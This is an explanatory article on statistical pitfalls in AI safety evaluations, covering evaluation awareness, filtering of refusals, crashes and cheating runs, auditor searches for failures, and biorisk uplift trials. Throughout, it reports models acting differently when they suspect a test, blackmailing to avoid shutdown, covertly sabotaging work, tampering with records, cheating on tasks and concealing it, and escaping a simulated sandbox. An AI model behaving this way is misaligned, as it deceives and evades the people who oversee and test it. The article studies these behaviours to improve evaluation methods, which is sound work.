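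Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. They confirmed flaws in 84% of these items in the benchmark with the highest rate, so that figure overstates the typical result. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they found 16 flawed items that an earlier revision had missed. Some marking errors were trivial, such as accepting "$7" but not "$7.00".

The method can't detect a completely impossible task, or a test so lenient that everyone passes, because an item with the same result for every model has no correlation with other items. It can also flag a sound item that needs an unusual skill. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

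However items are flagged, reviewers can judge each one before they see how models did on it. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro did roughly this, forming a view from the task, its tests and the reference solution before reading the filter's analysis. Evaluators should also check a random sample of the items that weren't flagged, including ones that models passed. In the invented example with 370 passes, a random check of 100 would find about 14 wrongly accepted solutions. That suggests about 50 in total, more than the 30 wrongly rejected solutions, so correcting only the failures would have moved the score in the wrong direction.

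In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. With both scores and a list of the removed items, readers who disagree with some removals can restore those items and recalculate.

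## What happens when runs are filtered by what the model said or did?

Safety evaluators often sort finished runs by what the model said or did. They compare runs in which the model says it may be in a test with runs in which it doesn't, or leave out runs in which it refused, crashed or cheated. The groups can differ in ways the evaluators didn't choose, as in the earlier example of keeping only the runs with double-checking.

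Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. Researchers call it verbalised when it appears in the model's answer or its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Evaluators worry that this recognition will make a model behave better, and so look safer than it is. The obvious way to check is to split the runs by whether the model mentioned a test.

### A gap with no effect behind it

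Suppose an evaluator runs a model once in each of 1,000 scenarios that tempt it to misbehave. 500 are obviously tests, perhaps because the only email in the inbox is an incriminating one, and the other 500 are realistic. The model mentions being tested in 80% of the obvious scenarios and 10% of the realistic ones. It misbehaves in 2% of the obvious scenarios and 12% of the realistic ones, and within each group the rate is the same whether or not it has mentioned being tested.

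| Scenarios | Aware runs | Misbehaved | Unaware runs | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 400 | 8 (2%) | 100 | 2 (2%) |
| Realistic | 50 | 6 (12%) | 450 | 54 (12%) |
| All | 450 | 14 (3.1%) | 550 | 56 (10.2%) |

The model misbehaves more than three times as often in the unaware runs, although awareness has no effect in either kind of scenario. The split changed the mix of scenarios, just as the filter for questions containing a number changed the mix of formats. 89% of the aware runs come from obvious scenarios, while 82% of the unaware runs come from realistic ones. The kind of scenario affects both what the model says and how it behaves, which epidemiologists call confounding.

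Planning a split like this in advance doesn't help. Publishing both slices doesn't either, because both percentages are correct and readers will still draw the wrong conclusion from the gap. More data makes the mistake more convincing. With 100 times as many scenarios, the gap would still be 7.1 points, but its standard error would fall from about 1.5 points to about 0.15.

Dropping the aware runs can make the estimate more accurate. If real use resembles the realistic scenarios, the true rate is 12%, and the unaware runs give 10.2% while the full set gives 7%. The unaware runs come closer only because the filter removes most of the obvious scenarios, so the evaluator could do better by reporting the realistic scenarios on their own.

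The same split can also make awareness seem to increase misbehaviour when it has no effect. This can happen when a scenario looks like a test because the temptation in it is unusually strong. If the model misbehaves in 12% of runs in the obvious scenarios and 2% in the realistic ones, whether or not it is aware, the misbehaviour rate will be 10.9% in the aware runs and 3.8% in the unaware runs. A split can also hide a real effect. Suppose awareness halves misbehaviour, from 12% to 6% in the obvious scenarios and from 4% to 2% in the realistic ones. The split would then show misbehaviour in 5.6% of the aware runs and 5.5% of the unaware ones.

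Awareness varies between kinds of test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) found that, during one part of o3's training, the share of runs in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was.

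An evaluator can control for differences between scenarios by running each one many times and comparing its aware and unaware runs. Scenarios that produce only one kind of run will drop out. With 10 runs each, about 35% of the realistic scenarios in the first example would have no aware run, and about 11% of the obvious ones would have no unaware run. Even for the scenarios that remain, the comparison can't show whether the model decided to behave well before or after it remarked that the situation looks like a test.

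In its 2025 blackmail experiments, Anthropic put models in a simulated job where blackmail could save them from being shut down, and compared runs by whether the model thought the situation was real. According to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when its reasoning said that it was in a real deployment. The runs used the same basic scenario, so a different mix of scenarios is unlikely to explain the gap. But Anthropic didn't control what the model concluded. The model may have held back because it suspected a test, or it may have been more likely to treat the situation as real when it was already heading towards blackmail.

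Other natural splits contain too few runs to support much of a conclusion. For example, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged a project in 7 of 12 aware runs and 4 of 8 unaware ones.

### Adding and removing the remark

To find out whether awareness changes behaviour, researchers have to change the awareness themselves. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) did this with eight open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. They used four benchmarks of 500 items each, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They made three kinds of comparison, always between answers to the same prompt.

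For the natural split, they ran each prompt 10 times and compared the most common answer in the aware runs with the most common answer in the unaware runs. For the insertion experiment, they took reasoning that didn't mention a test, added a sentence that did, and let the model continue. For the removal experiment, they cut the reasoning off just before the first mention of a test and had the model continue until it finished without mentioning one. Each experiment had a control. For insertion, for example, they added a sentence of self-reflection unrelated to tests.

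They measured the size of each effect with Cohen's $\omega$. In its standard form, this is

$$\omega = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(p_i - q_i)^2}{q_i}}$$

where $q_i$ is the share of answers in category $i$ without the awareness remark and $p_i$ is the share with it. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one.

| Comparison | Largest $\omega$ on any benchmark, all models pooled |
|---|---|
| Natural split | 0.31 |
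| Remark removed | 0.12 |
| Remark inserted a third of the way through | 0.06 |

The natural split gave the largest effects, mainly on the safety benchmark, though even there the answers shifted by at most 3.7 percentage points. This would be expected if some of the natural gap comes from models settling on an answer before mentioning the test. When Knecht and colleagues inserted the remark before any reasoning, the models gave noncommittal political answers 11.3 points more often ($\omega$ = 0.27), but inserting it a third of the way through had almost no effect on the same benchmark ($\omega$ = 0.01).

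However, $\omega$ can be small even when the rate of a rare behaviour changes by a large proportion. If awareness cut misbehaviour from 2% to 1%, $\omega$ would be only 0.07, and if it eliminated misbehaviour, $\omega$ would be 0.14. Knecht and colleagues acknowledge that the models rarely misbehaved on their safety and alignment benchmarks, which left little room for improvement.

Pooling the models also hid some larger effects. On the political benchmark, GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers while other models became more noncommittal, and these shifts partly cancelled out. Most of the effect on safety came from one model, Qwen3-32B. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that this model makes two kinds of remark about being tested. Some describe a test of whether it can follow instructions, and others describe a test of whether it will respect its limits. On a set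 of safety prompts, it complied 24 to 46 points more often when it made the first kind of remark. If an evaluator puts both kinds in one "aware" slice, the average depends on how common each kind is.

Other experiments found clearer effects. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, edited the reasoning of o3. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed the model's remarks about evaluation and decreased when they inserted such remarks, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo's head (Hobbhahn, 2025). Hobbhahn gives no effect sizes, but says the change was statistically clear and that awareness didn't account for all of the model's behaviour. The talk also describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more when researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content.

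According to a summary by Ram Bharadwaj, the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found that verbalised awareness makes models look safer than they are. Knecht and colleagues object that the causal evidence in that work comes from one model on one benchmark. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers to a task called Donation Bet. Runs that mentioned an evaluation were somewhat less biased than the others, but starting every prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation reduced the bias much more. So comparing runs that mention an evaluation with runs that don't can also understate how much a model would change if it were sure it was in a test. However, the note said that the prompt was "designed to test your behavior", which is a stronger cue than a passing suspicion.

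The results may conflict because Knecht and colleagues tested open-weight models on benchmark questions, while OpenAI and Apollo tested o3 in scenarios where it could act covertly. OpenAI and Apollo also took their inserted remarks from other transcripts of the model's own reasoning, whereas Knecht and colleagues used a small set of general-purpose sentences, which may affect a model less. Awareness may also change behavior in different directions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, warn that a model may comply with harmful requests more readily if it thinks nothing real is at stake. Awareness probably has a large effect on some models in some tests and almost none in others. An evaluator therefore can't reuse a correction from another experiment and has to intervene on the model and scenarios being evaluated.

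These edits to the reasoning text cannot rule out awareness that the model never puts into words. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to use a certain programming style more often when the task looked like a test. They then resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. One model still used the style 7 percentage points more often on test-like tasks, and a smaller one used it 65 points more often.

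### When is an "unaware" run really unaware?

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from a think tank, cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. If these rates applied to the same 1,000 runs, dropping the 23 that mentioned a test would leave 977, and the model could have recognised about 80% of those as tests too. (The ability to recognise a test doesn't mean that the model was thinking about it in every run.)

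Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell test prompts from ordinary ones in six open-weight models. It worked better than chance in every model, but its score had a correlation of less than 0.19 with whether the model mentioned a test. For four of the six models, a probe pointing in a random direction did at least as well. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch between the probe and what the models said than it looks, because the models rarely mentioned a test. If only 5% of answers mention a test, even perfect agreement would give a correlation of 0.38.

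The opposite problem arises when a model talks about tests nearly all the time. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which, in 96% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. At that rate, 1,000 runs would include only 40 in which the model did not consider this. If it misbehaved in 4 of those 40, the standard error on that 10% rate would be 4.7 points, compared with about 1 point for the same rate across all 1,000. Comparing runs of the same scenario would also be difficult. If the 96% rate held in every scenario and the evaluator ran each one 10 times, about two thirds of the scenarios would have no runs in which the model did not consider whether it was being evaluated.

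The 40 runs would probably be unusual as well. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 runs come from scenarios where the model mentions a test 99% of the time, and 100 come from scenarios where it does so 69% of the time. Those 100 runs are a tenth of the test but include 31 of the 40 unaware runs. In other unaware runs, the model may have refused at once and written almost no reasoning.

Small labelling errors also matter much more in a slice this small. If the model actually mentioned a test in 980 runs and the evaluator's detector missed 2% of them, about 20 of the 40 "unaware" runs would be in the wrong slice. Which runs belong in the slice also depends on how "unaware" is defined, since a model that raises the possibility that it's in a test and then rejects it has still "considered" it.

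cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a much lower figure for the same model. In Anthropic's own audits, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts got a high score for evaluation awareness. But the scoring guide reserves high scores for transcripts in which awareness appears to shape a choice the model makes. If the model notices a test and carries on as before, the transcript gets a low score. The label therefore assumes the very effect that an evaluator would want to measure, and comparing high-scoring transcripts with the rest can't show whether awareness matters. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how far awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

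Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model said so often that it was being tested. That is reasonable when the question is whether good behaviour is genuine, but a model that misbehaves while suspecting a test has still misbehaved. In a July 2026 UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the setting isn't real. Dropping every run with a remark like that would have removed some of the worst failures.

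### Changing the test instead of deleting runs

Evaluators can also make the test more convincing, so that the tested model mentions being tested in fewer runs. In Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated audits, an AI auditor follows a short brief, called a seed instruction, and simulates the user and the surroundings while the tested model responds. Other models then score the transcript.

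Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism classifier, a language model that checks each of the auditor's moves. If the auditor does something implausible, such as returning a file that contradicts an earlier one, the classifier triggers a rewrite before anything reaches the tested model. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions by hand, for example adding specific names and locations.

The classifier acts on the auditor's next move before the tested model responds to it, so it can't remove a run based on how the model behaved. Every run stays in the denominator, though some become different tests from what they would have been. A filter on finished runs doesn't change the tests, but it makes which runs count depend on what the model said. The model's behavior can still affect what the classifier acts on, because the auditor's moves depend on what the model said earlier in the conversation.

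Anthropic tested the classifier and the new seeds on 10 models. For Claude models, the classifier alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a rate of 20% would fall to about 11% with both. They mostly measure awareness that models state. Anthropic expects unstated awareness to fall too but has no firm evidence of how much. Because it revised the seeds by checking whether models still mentioned a test, models may believe the new scenarios are real, or they may suspect a test without saying so.

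The classifier must ignore some suspicious features. Anthropic distinguishes cues that come from the surroundings, such as inconsistent tool responses, from cues that are part of the task, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals. Removing the task cues could remove the temptation that the test is meant to measure.

Misbehaviour rates stayed broadly similar for most models, but this doesn't establish that awareness had little effect, because the rewrites changed more than awareness. Several models took drastic action on their own initiative less often. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was probably because some models missed the opportunities for misbehaviour, which now came later and sat among ordinary material. A lower rate of misbehaviour in a more realistic test could therefore mean that the model never noticed its chance. An evaluator could check for this by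 counting how many runs contain evidence that the model saw the opportunity, though that count would again depend on what the model wrote.

### Refusals, crashes and cheating

Dropping runs also changes the denominator of a rate. Suppose model A refuses 60 of 100 tasks and sabotages 4, while model B refuses none and sabotages 6. A looks safer if refused tasks are counted (4% against 6%) but worse if they are dropped (10% against 6%). A company that wants to know how often a request will end in sabotage needs the rates for all tasks. The rates for accepted tasks are needed to judge how far to trust work that a model has accepted, though A may have accepted quite different tasks from B.

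*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused the tasks. Refusals leave fewer completed tasks, which makes the absence of sabotage weaker evidence. With no sabotage in 100 completed tasks, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. If the model refused 60 of those tasks and completed 40, that limit rises to about 7% for tasks it accepts. Excluding refusals can also make a success rate look higher. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's December research, gives a success rate for escaping a simulated sandbox that leaves out refusals. Refusals were 64% of the runs, so the rate across all runs was about a third as high.

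Dropping a crashed run does little harm if the server failed for reasons unrelated to the model. But if the run crashed because the model got stuck in a loop until it ran out of time, that counts as a failure, and dropping the run raises the model's score.

Cheating can change a result even more. METR (2026) had to decide how to count cheating when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

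The table compares the three ways of counting cheating. The invented example has 100 runs, of which 40 are honest successes, 30 are honest failures and 30 involve cheating.

| How the evaluator counts cheating runs | Success rate in the invented example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 40% | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Dropped | 57% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
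| As successes | 70% | More than 270 hours |

Dropping the cheating runs assumes that the model would have succeeded honestly in those runs as often as it did in the others. If it cheats mainly when it's stuck, the resulting 57% is too high. Without knowing how the model would have done in those runs had it not cheated, the evaluator can say only that the honest success rate is between 40% and 70%.

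For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is largely why the interval is so wide. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores and the general trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

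All three methods require the evaluator to find the cheating first. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some runs. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. UK AISI uses an automated monitor and also reads transcripts by hand, and it warns that the monitor may miss some cases. In the invented example, if the evaluator missed 6 of the 30 cheating runs and recorded them as honest successes, counting the other 24 as failures would give a success rate of 46% instead of 40%, and dropping them would give 61% instead of 57%.

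## Is an auditor who searches for failures making the same mistake?

Safety auditors often try many scenarios on a model, rewrite the promising ones and report the worst behaviour they find. This resembles trying 20 slices and reporting the best, but whether it misleads depends on what the auditor then claims. Searching is a fair way to show that a failure exists ("this model sometimes sabotages its work"), as long as the failure happens again on fresh runs. It tends to bias claims about rates ("it sabotages 20% of its tasks") and rankings ("it sabotages more than its rivals do").

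### What can a search establish?

Suppose an auditor writes 200 scenarios. In 10 of them, model A sabotages its task 20% of the time, and in the other 190 it never does. The auditor runs each scenario once, sees about two cases of sabotage, picks one of the scenarios where it happened, and runs that scenario 20 more times. On average, A sabotages the task in four of the new runs.

Those four runs show that the failure exists, and good behaviour in the other scenarios doesn't weaken the evidence. The contract-law score was different because a model with no special skill at contract law will sometimes get 26 of 30 questions right. If A's true rate of sabotage in that scenario were 1%, the chance of it sabotaging four or more of 20 fresh runs would be less than 1 in 20,000. Anthropic took a similar view when it released Petri, its automated auditing tool, saying that individual cases of concerning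 behaviour are informative whatever the summary scores show.

The fresh runs matter because the original case could be a marking error. An automated judge that wrongly flags 1% of transcripts will produce about 100 false cases in a search of 10,000. Someone should also read the transcripts, since a judge may make the same mistake on every run of a scenario.

The rate is harder to interpret. The new runs give a fair estimate of how often A fails in the chosen scenario, but its average failure rate across all 200 scenarios is 1%. Even that 1% applies only to the auditor's list, not to ordinary use. If the auditor also rewrites the scenario to make sabotage more likely, the rate measured there can be even further from the rate in ordinary use.

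To see how the search affects rankings, suppose model B also fails 20% of the time in 10 of the 200 scenarios, but its weak spots are unrelated to A's. The two models are equally safe across the whole list. Yet in a scenario the auditor picked because A failed, A's failure rate is 20% and B's averages 1%. If the auditor had searched on B, the result would be reversed. A hard subset built from one model's failures has the same problem, and more runs make the wrong ranking look more certain.

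### The summer 2026 case studies

Lynch and colleagues ran a search like this for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They invented simulated workplaces, tested AI agents in them with Petri, read the transcripts and revised the scenarios, mostly while working with a few of the models. They then ran each of three scenarios 20 times on each of 12 or 13 models and had GPT-5.5 sort the transcripts by outcome.

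In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs (95% Wilson interval about 34% to 74%). Kimi K2.6 did so once, and the other ten models never did in 200 combined runs. So neither Gemini's failure nor the gap between it and a model with no cases was a fluke. If two models were equally likely to fail, all 11 cases would occur in one particular model only about once in 14,000 times.

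The intervals don't account for mistakes by the judge. But the judge reported covert sabotage in only one of the 220 runs by other models, so mistakes could explain Gemini's 11 cases only if it wrongly flagged Gemini's transcripts far more often. Lynch and colleagues published all 240 transcripts, so anyone can check the judge's decisions.

Even so, they warn against ranking models by these counts. They say that 20 runs are too few, and that a low rate may only mean they didn't find the version of the scenario most likely to make that model fail. The table lists the number of failures in 20 runs for five of the models and shows how much their order depends on the scenario.

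| Model | Covert sabotage | Tampering with records | Leaking confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| *Models that got most attention while the researchers revised the scenario* | *Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro* | *Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2* | *Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro* |

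Each scenario has a different worst model, and in two of the three it is one of the models that got the most attention. But attention doesn't guarantee a high count. Opus 4.5 got plenty in the first two scenarios and failed in 0 runs of the first and 2 of the second, so Gemini's 11 cases are probably not just a product of the search. Nobody knows how DeepSeek V4 would do if researchers had spent as long revising a sabotage scenario around it.

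The zeros are also less reassuring than they look. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with no failures in 20 runs, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

or 14%. A model that failed in one run out of 20 on average would get through all 20 without a failure 36% of the time. Pooling the ten models with no covert sabotage gives 0 in 200, which puts their average rate below about 1.5%. But that average would also fit nine models that never do it and one that does it 14% of the time.

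Opus 4.5 scored 0 out of 20 for leaks, even though one of the main case studies describes it coaching a person to disclose confidential information. The count included only leaks by the model itself, not by a person it had helped. Lynch and colleagues had also revised the scenario before that count, and Opus 4.5 had leaked more often in earlier versions.

They chose their main case studies from transcripts in which the model didn't mention being in a test. This filter is sensible for an existence claim because it shows that the failure doesn't depend on the model saying the situation is fake, though the model may still have suspected it. It would be a bad way to estimate a rate or the effect of awareness, for the reasons given in the last section. The gap between Gemini's aware and unaware runs (7 of 12 against 4 of 8) is 8 points with a standard error of about 23, so the true difference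 could easily be in either direction.

Comparing one model with itself is safer than comparing it with others. In a separate experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another model had followed its instructions. They used 18 transcripts of refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so they caution against comparing different companies' models. They also tested the same transcripts with different prompts, changing what the prompt said about how the labels would be used in training. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of calls with one version of the prompt and 3% with another. The choice of transcripts can't create that gap on its own, though the gap might be smaller on other transcripts.

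Estimating how often a model fails requires scenarios chosen without regard to whether it failed in them. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) suggests using Petri to discover a behaviour and a second tool, also called Bloom, to measure it. Bloom generates many new scenarios from a description of the behaviour. These scenarios are still designed to encourage the behaviour, so the resulting rate doesn't predict how often it occurs in ordinary use. The rate also depends on which model plays the auditor. In one test, the researchers compared ordinary models with copies instructed to behave oddly. For one odd behaviour, the scores of the two groups differed by about 6 points on a 10-point scale with most auditors, but by only 1 point when GPT-5 was the auditor.

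### What if the search is for good news?

Suppose a model sabotages 6% of its tasks under all conditions. Its developer divides 100 runs into five slices of 20 by the software the model used. Each slice has a 29% chance of containing no sabotage, and there is an 82% chance that at least one of the five contains none. If the slice without sabotage is the one where the model used a spreadsheet, for example, the developer can then report that the model is safe when it uses a spreadsheet.

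Exposing this mistake can take many new runs. Another 20 runs with the spreadsheet would also have no failures 29% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the developer would need 299 runs without a failure. An auditor who finds a failure that occurs half the time can usually reproduce it in two or three runs.

A false alarm and a false reassurance also have different costs. After a false alarm, a developer may waste weeks on an investigation or delay a release for nothing. After a false reassurance, it may release a dangerous model. If acting on a false alarm costs $F$ and ignoring a real danger costs $M$, acting is the cheaper choice on average when the probability of danger is above

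$$\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a danger would be 99 times as harmful as raising a false alarm, the developer should act on a 1% chance of danger. Evidence far too weak for a scientific paper could justify acting, but it wouldn't justify announcing that the danger is real, and people will stop listening to auditors who raise too many false alarms. Rankings don't have this asymmetry, because a false alarm about one model also makes its competitor look safer than it is.

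Medical researchers also treat harms differently from benefits. In its guidance on trial statistics, the FDA says that missing a real effect in safety data "is usually of more concern" than a false alarm. The *New England Journal of Medicine* doesn't require researchers to correct for multiple tests of harms, and accepts a false-alarm rate above 5%, according to *Understanding current practice, identifying barriers and exploring priorities for adverse event analysis*, a survey of trial statisticians. But the FDA is unlikely to accept a conclusion that a drug is safe when the conclusion rests only on exploratory subgroups.

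A result can also be reassuring only because the test was too weak to detect a problem. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* describes a trial with 171 patients that reported "no significant increase" in side effects. The test had only a 13% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one observed, and the results were compatible with an increase of nearly 7 points.

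### How can a correction hide a danger?

The simplest correction for multiple comparisons, Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5% but makes each real effect harder to detect. A trial can record several hundred kinds of side effect, and the review *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* warns that Bonferroni tends to be too strict for them and makes researchers more likely to miss true signals.

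A dispute over this correction followed OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biology experts and 50 students find information relevant to making biological threats. In each group, half the participants had only the internet and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone did five written tasks, and graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

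On average, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 points for students. Neither difference was significant after a Bonferroni correction, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction.

OpenAI doesn't give the number, but five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. Correcting for all of them would lower the significance threshold from 5% to 0.1%. With 25 people on each side, a test at the 5% level has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.7 standard deviations. At the 0.1% level, the chance falls to about 25%.

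Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was wrong and made the risk look smaller than it was. The Bonferroni correction guards against searching through many unrelated tests for a significant result, but this study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. Marcus also objected that a non-significant result from such small groups can't show there is no effect. Walsh (2024) also thought OpenAI's conclusion might overstate its results.

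Marcus's main point seems right. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects, and that missing a real risk may be far worse than a false alarm. On that evidence, "at most" is too strong. Readers also can't tell whether OpenAI chose total accuracy as the main test before seeing the results. Committing to that test in advance would have left little to dispute.

Some of Marcus's other evidence has the flaw that corrections are meant to prevent. On each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and Marcus compares this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent, and Marcus singled out the experts after seeing both groups' results. Marcus also highlights one task on which 4 of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4, against 1 of 25 without.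 Even if the task had been chosen in advance, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour about 17% of the time. Marcus did call for a larger follow-up with a single pre-registered test.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

A later trial came closer to that design. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on practical laboratory tasks that together stand in for the steps of making a virus. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, and the full analysis plan after it started but before they knew who was in which group.

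In the table, P is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference.

| Analysis | When the researchers chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks | Planned, main outcome | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without (P = 0.76) |
| Success at cell culture, all participants | Planned | 68.8% with AI, 55.3% without (P = 0.059) |
| Success at cell culture, regular attenders only | Planned, as a supporting analysis | 79.7% with AI, 62.5% without (P = 0.025) |
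| Time to success at cell culture | Planned, as exploratory | About six days sooner with AI (P = 0.02) |
| Whether AI helped some kinds of participant more | Mostly planned, as exploratory | No clear differences |
| Progress through the steps of each task | Exploratory | 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task |
| All tasks pooled | Post hoc | 1.42 times the success rate with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

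Although the main outcome was planned, it gives little reassurance. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only nine of the 153 participants did. With so few successes, the test had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

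The cell-culture result for regular attenders is weaker than its P value suggests. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately and didn't correct for multiple comparisons, because they considered each task a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would require a P value below 0.0125. The AI group had 11 more successes than the internet group both among all participants (53 against 42) and among regular attenders (51 against 40). Restricting the analysis to regular attenders removed 25 people, 21 of whom had failed, so the same difference of 11 looked larger relative to the number of participants.

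The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, but these aren't 22 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

The post-hoc estimate is probably the best guide to the size of the effect, even though it can't prove that there is one. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks because so few people had completed them. They chose among four statistical models by how well each predicted data left out of the fit, not by how large an effect it showed. The other three models gave similar pooled estimates. The interval around the estimate still includes the possibility of no effect. Hong and colleagues also use its upper end to argue that AI is unlikely to raise success on a typical task by more than a factor of 2.6. This reassuring claim deserves as much caution as an alarming one would, because it also comes from a post-hoc analysis. They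 warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

Not every late decision causes selection bias. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial had ended, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one. They still didn't know who had used AI, so they couldn't have picked the new mark to favour either group.

Together, the results suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help, at least with cell culture. An auditor with a suspicious transcript can rerun the scenario the same day, but checking whether the models helped novices would take another eight weeks in a laboratory and probably far more than 153 people. Developers had also already replaced the models by the time Hong and colleagues published.

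## Does reporting every slice remove the bias?

The contract-law score of 87% would mislead far fewer people if it appeared in a list of every topic the analyst had looked at. Publishing every slice hides no results and lets readers count the comparisons. Readers who care only about the items on the list also have no wider population to misjudge. A reader who doubts a score can often test the model again the same day, whereas a doctor who doubts a subgroup result may need thousands of new patients. By this reasoning, medicine's warnings about post-hoc subgroups would mostly not apply to AI evaluations.

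Much of this is right, but somebody still has to choose the slices, and readers still have to choose which rows to believe.

### Two equal models and 57 subjects

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam for language models with 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions. Suppose models A and B are equally good at every subject, and an evaluator tests each subject for a difference in either direction at the 5% level. On average, about three subjects (57 × 0.05) will show a "significant" difference. The chance that at least one will is $1 - 0.95^{57}$, or about 95%.

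If the evaluator publishes only those three subjects, readers will think they have learned where the models differ. The full table also shows the other 54, and a reader who knows that three false alarms are normal will see little reason to think the models differ. But equal models would show seven or more significant subjects only about 2% of the time, so a table with 15 is strong evidence of real differences, though it doesn't show which of the 15 are false alarms.

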